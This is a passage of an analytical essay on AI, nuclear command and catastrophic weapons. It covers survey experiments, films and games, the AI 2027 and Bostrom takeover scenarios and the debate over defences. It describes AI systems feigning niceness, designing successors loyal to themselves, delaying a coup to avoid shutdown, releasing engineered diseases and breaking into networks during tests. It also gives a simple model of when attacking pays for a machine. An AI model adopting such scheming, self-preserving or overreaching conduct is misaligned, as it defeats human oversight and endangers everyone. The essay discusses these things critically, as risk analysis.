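| Participants | 800 UK adults, September 2023 | About 1,060 UK adults, February 2024 | 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 |
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO defies the threat | Up 12.3 points | Up | No significant change (about 39% in both versions) |
| Support for defying the threat | Down | No significant change | Down about 9 points |
| Chance of an accidental launch | Up over 13 points | Up | No significant change |

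In Study 1, 20% of those who read the computer version (roughly 80 people) strongly opposed defying Putin, compared with 10.9% of those who read the human version (44 people). Support for defiance was still fairly high, at 42% to 47%. Schwartz and Horowitz think this partly reflects Britain's commitment to Estonia and a suspicion that Russia was bluffing. The perceived chance of nuclear use was 12.3 points higher with the computer version, a modest increase given that readers were told outright that the computer would fire.

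Study 1 also told participants that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz worried that this wording was too strong, because a real system might let someone override it. In Study 2 they removed the sentence, along with the matching one about Putin's decision. People still found the computer's threat more credible, but using a computer no longer made a significant difference to their willingness to defy the threat. Either the effect on defiance depends on believing that nobody can stop the machine, or it is small enough for a survey of this size to miss. Study 2's wording is probably closer to a system that a government would build, so its weaker result is a better guide to real crises.

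### What moved the members of Parliament

The members of Parliament thought Russia was about equally likely to fire whether Putin or the computer was in charge, yet they were less willing to defy the computer.

Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations, neither of which the study tested. First, the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates for the computer, which is unfamiliar and cannot be reasoned with. Someone who is very unsure about a catastrophe may prefer the safer course even if their best guess has not changed. The researchers compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is better to believe in God in case hell is real. Second, politicians may find backing down easier to justify to voters when they can blame an unprecedented machine.

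The result may also be less solid than it looks. Nine points among 117 politicians is ten or eleven people. If the computer made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance about 2% of the time. That is below the usual 5% threshold, but the researchers tested three outcomes, and a strict correction for that lowers the threshold to about 1.7%, which makes the result borderline. Each politician also read both versions, which makes a small sample more informative but may have shown some of them what the study was about.

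The preprint, *Out of the Loop*, also compares the nuclear threats with a vague warning from Putin, which participants read first and which did not mention nuclear weapons. Moving from the vague warning to an explicit nuclear threat under human control shifted the politicians' willingness to defy him by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale. Putting the computer in charge shifted it by another 0.18 points, about half as much.

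### The fear of accidents

The public's fear of accidents complicates the argument that automation helps a blackmailer. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that people who fear an accident may be more willing to back down. But as with Colossus's victims, obeying makes sense only if it makes the harm much less likely than refusing does. In Study 1, the computer raised the perceived chance of a nuclear strike after defiance by 12.3 points, and the perceived chance of a mistaken launch while NATO held back by over 13 points. The gap between the two hardly changed, so on this calculation the participants gained no new reason to obey.

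Yet more of them strongly opposed defiance. They may not have made the calculation, or they may have thought that giving in would end the crisis sooner, so that Russia would switch the computer off and the risk of an accident would pass. That reasoning would help a blackmailer only if his victims believed he would switch the computer off afterwards.

Schwartz and Horowitz expected people to fear accidents more when a computer was in charge. Their reasons included the novelty of the technology, the flight-control software involved in the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, errors by ChatGPT, and the dystopian picture of nuclear automation in popular culture. They acknowledge in the preprint that they could not separate these causes. The experiments therefore show that automation made the British public more afraid of an accident, but not that films contributed to that fear.

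The politicians presumably grew up with many of the same films, and they showed no significant increase in fear. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that politicians may be more confident that a government would test such a system first. The sample of 117 politicians could also have been too small to detect a modest increase. To test whether films matter, researchers could show half the participants a clip from *Dr. Strangelove* or *WarGames* before they read about Estonia, and show the other half something unrelated.

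## Poison instead of radiation: machines with chemical and biological weapons

In the Estonia experiments, the computer can frighten Britain only because Putin has announced what it will do. A machine whose only goal was to kill people would do better to tell nobody. Poison or disease would suit it better than a missile, because its victims might not know who had attacked them, or even that anyone had. Storytellers have linked machines with poison since at least the 1970s, though the early examples are much less ambitious.

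### A refinery and a laboratory

In *The Green Death*, a *Doctor Who* story the BBC broadcast in six parts in May and June 1973, a company called Global Chemicals refines oil beside a disused Welsh coal mine. The company claims its new process makes more petrol with hardly any waste, but it pumps the waste down the mine, where the green sludge kills miners who touch it and makes maggots grow enormous. The company takes orders from BOSS, a talking computer connected to the brain of the director, Stevens.

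BOSS wants to control people's minds, starting with the company's staff. The sludge is a by-product of the business BOSS runs, and BOSS does not use it as a weapon. The poison reaches one valley, and BOSS cannot threaten anyone with it while the company denies that it exists. The Doctor frees Stevens from the computer's control, and Stevens destroys BOSS and himself.

Producer Barry Letts wanted a story about pollution after reading articles in *The Ecologist*, so this story does seem to reflect a worry that people already had. But that worry was about chemical companies, and the plot would work almost as well if a human director had hidden the waste.

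GLaDOS, the computer in Valve's game *Portal* (2007), uses poison on purpose. She runs a sealed laboratory and puts the player's character, Chell, through dangerous tests, promising her cake at the end. After the last test, GLaDOS tries to burn her instead. Chell escapes, finds GLaDOS and burns a part that has fallen off her. GLaDOS then explains that the part was a morality core, which the scientists fitted to make her stop flooding the building with neurotoxin. She releases the neurotoxin again, and Chell has a few minutes to destroy her.

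The writers never say which neurotoxin GLaDOS uses, and it fills only one building. She talks about it freely but demands nothing in return for stopping it, so Chell has nothing to gain by obeying. Earlier in the game, GLaDOS controls Chell with false promises, which work better while Chell does not yet know that GLaDOS wants to kill her.

### Why poison does not spread like fallout

The gas is dangerous in *Portal* because the walls keep it in. Outdoors, a cloud of gas thins out. If its length, width and height each grow tenfold, its concentration falls to a thousandth of what it was. Many poisons also break down in air, water or sunlight. A poison that lost half its strength every day would have about a thousandth of it left after ten days, when more than 99% of a cobalt bomb's cobalt-60 would still remain.

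Fallout can also harm people from a distance, but a chemical has to touch the body or get inside it. The wind could carry Szilard's dust round the world, but poisoning everyone would mean releasing the chemical close to nearly everyone at about the same time.

Even killing many people in one city has proved difficult. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, had plenty of money and tried hard to obtain biological weapons, but *AI and Cheap Weapons* recounts that it failed because its members lacked the expertise. The cult did make nerve gas, and its 1995 attack on the Tokyo underground injured thousands of people but killed fewer than twenty.

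Writers who want a poison to end the world therefore tend to choose something that copies itself. If cases of a disease kept doubling, a single case would grow to 8.6 billion, more than the number of people alive, after only 33 doublings. Real epidemics slow down long before that, because people recover, become immune and avoid one another. Even so, the software engineer Sean Goedecke put an engineered disease first when he ranked the ways people imagine an AI killing everyone.

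Writers who use disease face a different problem, because people notice when others fall ill. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) deals with this by separating the spreading from the killing. *Superintelligence 8*, a guide to one chapter of the book, describes the phases of his story. Researchers build a machine that helps to improve itself, and it becomes the main source of its own improvement. It then secretly makes a long-term plan while pretending to be nice, and later carries out the plan openly.

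By the last phase of Bostrom's scenario, the machine has scattered microscopic self-copying devices across the world, too thinly for anyone to detect. At a preset time, they multiply everywhere at once and produce either nerve gas or tiny robots that hunt people. The gas does not have to travel because its source is already beside every victim. Nobody has built such devices, and Bostrom doesn't explain how they would work.

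*Superintelligence* is a work of philosophy, and Bostrom puts no date on this attack. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* describes the book as an attempt to bring the rigour of analytic philosophy to a messy collection of ideas from the margins of academic thought. Bostrom uses the nerve gas as an illustration and adds that a machine this capable could probably devise more effective ways of killing. The example is therefore not evidence for his argument, and a chemist who proved the gas impossible would not have refuted it. The argument depends on whether great intelligence would bring enough power to defeat everybody else. In a review of the book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted that it necessarily would.

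### A forecast that ends in an epidemic

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (April 2025) offered a much more detailed story as their best guess about the next few years. Humanity dies out in one of its two endings, called "race".

In that ending, an American company keeps using an AI system even though its own researchers suspect the system is working against them. The system designs a successor that is loyal to it rather than to the company, and the successor wins the American government's trust. By 2029 the United States and China have built up arsenals that include insect-sized drones that poison soldiers. The two countries agree to stop the buildup and replace their separate AI systems with a joint one called Consensus-1. The American and Chinese systems have designed Consensus-1 to serve their own goals, although it is supposed to serve everybody.

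In *AI 2027*, Consensus-1 decides in mid-2030 that people are in the way of its factories. It releases a dozen diseases that spread quietly until almost everyone is infected, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors. As in Bostrom's story, the machine spreads the danger first and kills later. *AI 2027* doesn't explain how the spray solves the old problem of reaching everyone with a chemical, though by then Consensus-1 has robots and factories all over the world.

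Consensus-1 never makes a threat, although the columnist Ross Douthat imagined a machine god "threatening to kill us all" when he interviewed Kokotajlo on his *New York Times* podcast, Interesting Times. He also asked when Skynet would be fully operational. Colossus threatens people because it needs them to obey. Consensus-1 has robots to do its work, and a threat would only give people a reason to resist while some of them still could. Its plan also depends on secrecy, whereas the Soviet machine in *Dr. Strangelove* is useless because it is kept secret.

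Threats do matter earlier in the story, when the enemies are human. The American system tells its generals that China is building terrifying weapons, and the Chinese system makes the same argument in Beijing. The American generals put aside their discomfort at removing humans from decisions. For a while, people also hold the machine back without knowing it. In December 2027 it could attempt a coup, but people might still be able to shut it down, so it decides to gain power gradually. Some people warn about the machine, but others ignore them, partly because earlier warnings about AI and biological weapons had not come true.

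### What makes it a forecast

Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario differs from *Portal* mainly in its aim, which they say was predictive accuracy. They worked forward from the present, asking at each stage what would happen next, then threw the result away and started again. They extrapolated trends in computing power and AI performance, ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out a situation, and took comments from more than 100 people. Kokotajlo had written a scenario in 2021 that correctly predicted several later developments. They chose a concrete story because vague claims about the future are hard to check, and they offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios.

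They consider the part up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than the rest, and they compare forecasting later events to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. The title refers to the year they thought most likely for AI that matches people at most mental work, though their median estimates were somewhat later. The blogger Scott Alexander, one of the five authors, rewrote the text to make it engaging, and they say the fun parts are his.

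The details make the ending easy to remember, but each one makes it less likely to come true exactly as written. If the attack needs five things to go as described, and each has an 80% chance given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is 0.8^5, or about 33%. The forecast could be wrong about the spray even if AI does turn out to be dangerous. It could also be right about the next year of AI research but wrong about 2030, because the trends it extrapolates are little help in predicting how a machine would choose to use its power.

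### Defences that the machine would know about

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, criticised the ending. Kokotajlo (2025) reposted Buterin's essay with replies in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. Buterin's main complaint is that the machine gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. In the story, medicine cures cancer and ageing by 2029, so he thinks people should also have much better protection against disease.

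He suggests cleaner indoor air, tests that tell people within hours that they are infected, and ways of strengthening the immune system. By his rough estimates these would cut the spread of an airborne disease by factors of 4, 3 and 1.5. If the effects multiply, the total reduction is

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

One person with measles typically infects 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune. Dividing by 18 reduces this to between about 0.7 and 1. An outbreak dies out when each case leads to less than one new case on average, so on these figures the defences would just about stop measles. But the three factors are guesses, and measles is a natural disease, unlike the ones in the story.

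Buterin does not claim that people would win easily. He argues that a good chance of even partial failure would discourage a machine that already had a strong position. This brings deterrence back into the story in a different form. Nobody threatens to punish the machine, but it may hold back because it expects the attack to fail, which strategists call deterrence by denial. A simple model shows how well the defences would have to work. Let

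- p be the chance that the attack succeeds;
- G be what success is worth to the machine;
- F be what it has left after a failure; and
- K be what it already has if it does not attack.

The machine gains by attacking only if pG + (1 − p)F > K, which is the same as

p > (K − F) / (G − F)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a successful attack is worth 100 to a machine and a failed one is worth 0. If the machine already gets most of what it wants, not attacking might be worth 90, and it would attack only if it were more than 90% sure of success. If it expected its owners to switch it off soon, not attacking might be worth 20, and a chance of just over 20% would be enough. So fairly modest defences could restrain a machine as comfortable as Consensus-1, but might not restrain a desperate one. The defences could work even if nobody suspected the machine, as long as it knew about them.

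Kokotajlo accepts part of the criticism. He says real events would probably be less "clean" than the story, perhaps more like a messy war, and that he and his co-authors were trying to keep the story short and simple. But he does not think defences would save people by 2030, because the best AI systems, which would design those defences, would all be on the same side by then. They could support many impressive safety projects and neglect the few that would stop the AIs. People who survived the first attack could also still lose the war that followed.

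Tom Davidson, another researcher, thought people might notice the neglect. A company could ask its AI for the fifty most promising defences and compare them with a list made by human experts, and an obvious gap would be suspicious. Kokotajlo doubted that enough people would agree on what the gap meant. Davidson also suggested that one untrustworthy AI might betray the others to people. Another commenter, GideonF, thought an AI might offer to help people defeat its rivals in return for most of the resources that anyone could ever reach. Thane Ruthenis replied to GideonF that people could not check or enforce a promise from a machine so much cleverer than them. If so, people might believe the machine's threats but would have no reason to believe its promises.

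The argument therefore depends on whether one company's systems would dominate. *Thoughts on AI 2027* objects that the leading companies are close together and that researchers carry knowledge between them when they change jobs. Kokotajlo said he would be more hopeful if several American companies were within three months of the lead, though at least one would still need an AI that people could trust. His group, the AI Futures Project, later explored this possibility in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), which gives the leading company two strong rivals that are only a month behind.

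### Help for people who want such weapons

AI developers already test their systems for dangerous knowledge of chemistry and biology, mainly to find out how much a system would help a person or group who wanted a chemical or biological weapon. Unlike in these stories, a human supplies the purpose and does the work, so a high score does not mean that the system would try to kill anyone.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, uses two thresholds for how much a model could help with chemical and biological weapons. *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary, defines the first, CB-1, as significantly helping people with basic technical training get and use a known weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a model now reaches the second, CB-2, if it could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development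 of a new weapon.

In its June 2026 safety report *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic judged that Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5 were above the first threshold, CB-1, but below the second, CB-2. The company called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July, it also placed Claude Opus 5 between the two thresholds.

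Anthropic's smaller models have been catching up with its larger ones. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5 would give only limited help to people who could not otherwise develop chemical or biological weapons. In September it released the successor, Sonnet 5.5, which it treated as having CB-1 capabilities and gave the same protections against misuse as Opus 5.

The second threshold, for new weapons, used to refer to helping expert-backed teams with moderate resources, and now refers to replacing the best experts. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but replacing an expert sounds harder than helping one. Anthropic also says Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers, which might have been harder to reconcile with a finding of "not reached" under the older wording.

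Outsiders also have limited ways to check the result. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examined the public evidence for Anthropic's conclusion that this later model, too, was below CB-2. The reviewers found that the conclusion relied on evaluations that take a lot of human work. As far as they knew, the newest automated test for the threshold dated from May.

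How much such help would matter in practice is disputed. Aum Shinrikyo's failures suggest that money and determination cannot easily replace skill. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for RAND, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on the need for skill and may create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to make an explosive. His case shows that one determined person can learn a difficult process, though an explosive is very different from a disease that could kill everyone. An earlier forecast, *AI and Biological Risk*, predicted that AI would be able to help novices with biological weapons by late 2025 and help experts develop new ones by late 2026. Anthropic's findings fit the first date fairly well, and its unclear judgment about Mythos 5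 suggests that the second may also be roughly right.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports a study in which 272 researchers put the chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and similar means of mass harm at 12% by 2030, even with efforts to prevent it. They counted any event that killed more than a million people or did $100 billion of damage. A million people is about 0.012% of humanity, so such an event could be one of the worst attacks in history and still fall far short of the ending of *AI 2027*.

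A machine that did this by itself would also need other abilities. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's finding that current systems could not make humanity lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding what they do, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting being shut down. Axios adds that AI agents, systems that act through software, have recently done harmful things on their own. Those cases are relevant to whether a machine might act without orders, which the chemical and biological thresholds do not measure.

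## Mission: Impossible: the AI that seizes every arsenal

The Entity, the AI in Christopher McQuarrie's films *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023) and *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025), is a program loose on the internet that takes over the world's nuclear forces by breaking into the computers that control them. Nobody gives it weapons, whereas governments put Colossus and WOPR in charge of their missiles, and people let Consensus-1 run the factories where it makes its weapons.

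### From one submarine to nine arsenals

The first film opens on a Russian submarine under the ice. Its sonar shows another submarine firing a torpedo, and the captain fires back. The enemy then vanishes from the screen, because it was never there, and the captain's own torpedo turns round and sinks his boat.

American intelligence built the Entity for sabotage, but it has since escaped everyone's control. It breaks into the networks of banks, armies and intelligence agencies and then leaves, so their owners know it can return. It erases its human agent, Gabriel, from airport camera footage, and it imitates a colleague's voice to send the hero, Ethan Hunt, the wrong way through Venice. One agency has rooms of typists copying its files onto paper while it still trusts the files. Most governments would rather capture the Entity than destroy it, because whoever controlled it could deceive everyone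 else.

By the second film, the Entity has flooded the world with false information and gathered a cult of followers, some of them in government and the armed forces. It is taking over the nuclear forces of nine countries one after another, with the United States last. President Sloane's advisers urge her to attack the other eight countries before it can use their weapons. She takes the American missiles offline instead.

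A nuclear war would also destroy the computers that the Entity runs on, so it wants Hunt to let it into a South African bunker built to preserve digital records, where it could survive. Hunt's team recovers the Entity's original code from the sunken submarine, infects the Entity with a "poison pill", and traps it in a storage device when it retreats into the bunker.

### A machine that steals its weapons

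In *Colossus* and *WarGames*, the disaster begins when a government gives a machine control of its missiles. The government could have refused, as officials did when they heard about Kahn's doomsday machine. In the *Mission: Impossible* films, a country can keep its missiles under strict human control and still lose them to the Entity, an AI that eight of the nine nuclear governments had no part in building.

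Hunt also has no single building to attack. In Film Comment's *Impossible Reality* (2025), the film historian Tom Gunning picks out the words spoken at the start of the second film, presumably by the Entity. McQuarrie adapted them from an old description of God and ended with "There is no center." Colossus, by contrast, sits inside one mountain, and its builders know where it is.

In 1979 and 1980, officers exposed false alarms by comparing the warnings with data from satellites and radars. The Entity can defeat this check because it can get into both the warning system and the sensors and make them agree.

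The Entity could start a war without firing a missile, because each arsenal it takes gives Sloane a stronger reason to strike while she still controls her own weapons. That strike would start the war she is trying to prevent. Taking her missiles offline keeps them from both the Entity and her own advisers. She gives up the power to retaliate, but the threat of retaliation would not deter a machine that is trying to cause a nuclear war.

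People have leverage over the Entity that they never have over Colossus, because the Entity needs a bunker. While the bunker stays shut, a nuclear war would probably destroy the Entity too, so it has a reason to wait. The team then uses the bunker as bait. A program that did not care whether it survived would have no reason to wait or to enter the trap.

### What critics saw in it

Gunning enjoyed *The Final Reckoning* mainly for Tom Cruise's stunts. The film's threat reminds him of the pundits who predict that AI will extinguish human creativity, but he treats the plot as an excuse for the action. He compares it to the film serials of the 1910s, whose star Pearl White called the object that everyone was chasing "the weenie". In this film, everyone is chasing a pair of keys and a device for making the poison pill, which he finds a bit complex but thinks serves the same purpose.

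On this reading, McQuarrie could have used almost any other threat. The series had already tried a deadly virus, a stolen launch device and stolen plutonium. Ploughshares, a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, discusses the series' "steady nuclear weapons escalation" in its podcast episode *Mission Impossible(s)*. An AI with nuclear missiles was also an old idea. Colossus controlled two countries' missiles in a 1970 film, and viewers who knew it could fairly have called the Entity stale.

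The two films each earned more than $500 million worldwide, so unlike *Colossus*, they reached enough people to spread a fear. But many viewers presumably came for Cruise's stunts, such as climbing along the wing of a flying biplane.

### A film night at Camp David

President Biden watched *Dead Reckoning* at Camp David one weekend in 2023, and on 30 October he signed an executive order on AI. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, watched the film with him and told the Associated Press that if Biden had not already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about" (Fortune, 2023).

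Journalists went beyond Reed's account. Two days later, a second article in Fortune (2023) said that the Entity "helped inspire" the order. The A.V. Club went further with the headline *Joe Biden apparently started taking AI seriously after watching Mission*. Reed had said only that the film gave Biden more to worry about, and he did not connect the film with anything in the order.

The dates also make it unlikely that the film had a large effect on the order. The Independent reports that in the months before the signing, Biden met his science advisers twice about AI, raised it at two cabinet meetings and questioned industry leaders. Popverse points out that the order was months in the making and that nobody has said when he watched the film. The film reached American cinemas on 12 July 2023, and by 21 July the White House was saying publicly that it was developing an executive order, so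 officials had probably started work on it before then.

The order required developers of the most powerful AI systems to share their safety test results with the government. It also covered fake images and the risk that AI would help people make biological weapons, but it set no rule about who or what may launch nuclear missiles. Fake images are the closest link to the film, but Biden had already seen AI-made pictures of himself, which is a more direct explanation for their inclusion.

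Reed's remark is good evidence that the film added to one president's worries, but only weakly supports the claim that it changed his policy. The case for *WarGames* influencing Reagan is stronger, because Reagan asked a question that his officials had to answer. Any effect the film had on policy was brief, because President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Could a program get in?

Nuclear forces are harder to reach than a bank. American missile crews receive orders over dedicated military cables and radio links that do not use the public internet. Some of the equipment is very old, and one system for passing orders used eight-inch floppy disks until about 2019. But systems that are not connected to the internet can still be attacked. The Stuxnet virus, discovered in 2010, damaged machines at an Iranian uranium plant that had no internet connection, probably after somebody carried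 it in on a memory stick. The new American systems will also contain much more software than the ones they replace, which gives an attacker more possible flaws to exploit.

A program that broke into the launch systems would still need people to fire the weapons. American missile officers have to turn keys. A British submarine's crew fires its missiles by hand, so the Entity would have to send the crew a convincing false order. Analysts think India and Pakistan store many of their warheads apart from their missiles, and a program can't attach them. The film's best answer to these problems is the Entity's human followers, some of whom could turn the keys.

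Seizing all nine arsenals is particularly unlikely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the program has a 50% chance of success against each country and that the nine attempts are independent. The chance that all nine succeed is

0.5^9 ≈ 0.2%

Even with a 90% chance in each country, it would take all nine only about 39% of the time. But a program needs only one arsenal to start a nuclear war. If its chance in each country were just 10%, it would still succeed somewhere with a probability of

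1 − 0.9^9 ≈ 61%

The attempts to seize each arsenal would not be fully independent, because two countries might use equipment with the same flaw, but the countries would have to share many flaws before the plot became likely. A film about a single stolen arsenal would be more believable and almost as frightening.

A program that breaks into computers without orders has become more realistic since the films came out. In an article for The Intercept, *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) recounts how AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic unexpectedly broke into other organisations' networks during tests. The systems were pursuing tasks that engineers had set, and there is no sign that they reached a nuclear command network.

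### Where AI meets nuclear weapons now

The Pentagon seems to be in no hurry to put AI in charge of its missiles. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who had warned about automation bias in 2024, wrote in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* in June 2026 that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat". Some work continues, such as using AI to protect nuclear command systems from hackers. But the Pentagon mostly wants AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and it used AI for analysis and planning in the recent war with Iran.

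These ordinary uses can still affect nuclear decisions, because a president relies on what analysts report. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, former American officials Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire discuss how AI is starting to enter nuclear command and early warning, and whether better data would reduce the risk of war or only make a crisis move faster.

They also consider whether AI could one day make the oceans "transparent" by finding submarines that now hide easily. This would be dangerous even if no computer controlled a weapon. In the model of Perimeter, with the same invented values and s again as the chance that leaders could still retaliate if they waited, they launch at once if

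0.68 × (1 − s) > 0.32

which means if s is below about 53%. A country whose submarines are safe has a much higher s, so its leaders wait. If an enemy's AI could find enough of the submarines, the same leaders would have a reason to launch on a warning that might be false.

Erin Dumbacher, writing in *Foreign Affairs*, worries more about deepfakes, which are convincing false videos or recordings. According to Dnes.bg's *Как фалшивите видеоклипове могат да доведат до края на света?*, a Bulgarian account of her article, she thinks one could persuade a leader that an enemy was about to strike. Similar fakes have already appeared in wartime. In 2022 one showed Ukraine's president telling Ukrainians to lay down their arms, and in 2023 another showed President Putin announcing a general mobilisation. She also fears that an AI system for analysing intelligence could raise a false alarm, and she wants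 people to keep control of early warning until engineers have dealt with AI's tendency to invent facts.

All these routes resemble the opening of *Dead Reckoning* more than the plot of its sequel. The submarine captain there controls his torpedo until he fires it, and he makes a reasonable decision based on false information.

### What governments have promised

The United States made its main commitment in its 2022 nuclear policy review, which promised to keep a person "in the loop" for everything critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to the evidence presidents see as well as the orders they give. Britain and France made similar promises that year.

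China joined them on a narrower point in November 2024, when Biden and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in Peru and both governments announced that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The announcement is not a treaty and does not define control, and neither country can inspect the other's computers to verify compliance. In June 2026, Scharre and Depp still called it a valuable first step that left much work to do.

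Russia still has made no comparable pledge, and it might have more to lose by making one. Introducing Vaddi and McGuire's discussion, ChinaTalk says that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command but the United States does not.

American legislators have tried to put the principle into law. In April 2023, three months before *Dead Reckoning* came out, Senator Edward Markey and several members of the House proposed to ban spending on any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. That Congress did not pass the bill, but its defence act for 2025 included a statement of policy that the use of AI should not weaken the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear orders. Such a statement is easier to set aside than a ban on spending, which would stop officials from paying for the system.

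In late 2025, more than 110 countries voted for a United Nations General Assembly resolution on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command systems. The United States and Russia voted against it, and the resolution is not binding. The following July, Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders met at the Vatican. Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin (2026) report in *AI for peace* that the group warned that AI was rapidly eroding human control over nuclear decisions and called for an end to the arms races in both AI and nuclear weapons.

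### The wrong danger?

Some writers object that stories about machines with minds of their own distract people from a more likely disaster. Psychologist Paul Slovic and security technology specialist Herbert Lin make a version of this argument in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026), published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. They say that today's AI could cause a nuclear war without launching a weapon, recommending a strike or intending harm, while people remain officially in charge. They are answering warnings from AI researchers rather than films, but their argument applies to the Entity too.

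Their evidence comes from a survey experiment in which nearly 3,000 American adults read about a winnable ground war with Iran that a nuclear strike on a city would end sooner, with no more American troops killed. Support for the strike was 31.6% among those told it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6% among those told it would kill 2 million. Slovic and Lin call this "psychic numbing", meaning that beyond a certain scale people stop feeling that more deaths are worse.

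The numbing was partial. If about half the participants read each version, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of four points, so the number of deaths did matter. But support for the strike fell by only about an eighth when the number of deaths was twenty times as high.

The participants then looked at both strikes side by side. Support for killing 2 million people fell to 5.1%, unsurprisingly, since the other strike ended the war while killing a twentieth as many people. More worryingly, 40% now supported one strike or the other. Seeing the larger massacre seems to have made the smaller one more acceptable.

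The experiment gave participants exact casualty figures. Slovic and Lin conclude that more accurate information would not be enough to protect leaders from bad judgment. They also argue that AI would make things worse by delivering warnings, images and interpretations, some of them false, faster than anyone can digest them. This seems plausible, but the experiment did not test it because it did not involve AI. In their example, AI correctly detects missile launchers on the move, but a worried official may still misread what the movement means.

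### The Chinese ship

Biddle makes the objection more forcefully, complaining that politicians and journalists are transfixed by rogue AI while few of them ask what the Pentagon is doing with AI. As proof, he offers an incident from the spring of 2026. His account relies on a CNN story, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

According to that story, an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about a Chinese ship in the Middle East during the war with Iran. The chatbot combined secret signals intelligence with public information and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to turn this answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated through the military. Shortly before an operation to intercept the ship, officials examined the report more closely,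 discovered that a chatbot had helped produce it, and called off the operation.

All the sources are anonymous, but Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* gives the number of sources for each claim. Four people told CNN that the military moved to intercept the ship, two said that armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said that aircraft were already in the air. One person used the phrase "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The Pentagon did not reply to CNN's questions.

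This is reasonable evidence that the operation nearly happened, but much weaker evidence about what would have followed. Biddle writes that the incident "could have genuinely led to the extinction of the species". The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says a boarding would have caused a significant diplomatic incident, and that a broader conflict was possible only in the wrong circumstances.

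An older case supports the more cautious view. In 1993 American officials wrongly believed that a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy followed it for weeks, and inspectors eventually searched it in Saudi Arabia and found none. China was furious, but the two countries did not fight. A surprise armed boarding in the middle of a war would have been more dangerous. Still, if it had a one in ten chance of leading to shooting between the two countries, the shooting a one in ten chance of becoming a war, and the war a one in ten chance of becoming nuclear, the chance of nuclear war would have been one in a thousand. These numbers are invented, and even that chance would be an appalling risk to take over a ship's cargo, but it is too small to describe as "almost" a nuclear war.

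The *Yinhe* case also shows that intelligence officers could make this kind of mistake without AI. AI mainly makes such mistakes faster and more polished. One of CNN's sources said that "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster," according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, and the chatbot's error reached commanders in the same format as any other report. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* adds that intelligence officials feel pressure to work faster, and that one source knew of similar errors elsewhere. Shen Yi, an academic at Fudan University in Shanghai, told Feng (2026) much the same about speed and checking in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*.

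### What a crude story can still do

The ship incident partly supports the objection, because people were in charge throughout and a promise to keep humans in control of the launch would not have prevented the false report. A viewer who learned from *The Final Reckoning* to fear only a program that steals missiles would not have thought to check the analyst's work.

But people also stopped the operation, because they could look again and change their minds. A computer with authority to send the aircraft might not have stopped it. Human control is therefore worth defending even if it is not enough. People who will never read a paper on early warning can learn this from a film, since the rule that no machine should decide to launch is simple enough to explain in a crude story.

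Vaddi's experience suggests where this might help. He handled arms control at the White House under Biden, and recalled nuclear specialists asking why they should talk about AI when they already had so many other problems. He introduced the subject on ChinaTalk with Perimeter, *Terminator 2* and *WarGames* because he could expect his listeners to know them. His remarks do not show that any film helped bring about the agreement with China.

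*Dead Reckoning* could strengthen support for keeping promises like the American one of 2022, though it came too late to have prompted that promise or Markey's bill. Its opening scene would be more useful for this than the Entity's later conquests. In that scene, the captain makes the final decision, but a program controls what he sees. A president who kept the power to launch but relied on AI for the warning could be in the same position, which is why the American promise covers "informing" as well as "executing".

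## Language models given the machine's part

In a crisis, a president could rely partly on information from a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Researchers have therefore begun to put these models into imaginary nuclear crises and record what the models choose.

### Payne's twenty-one crises

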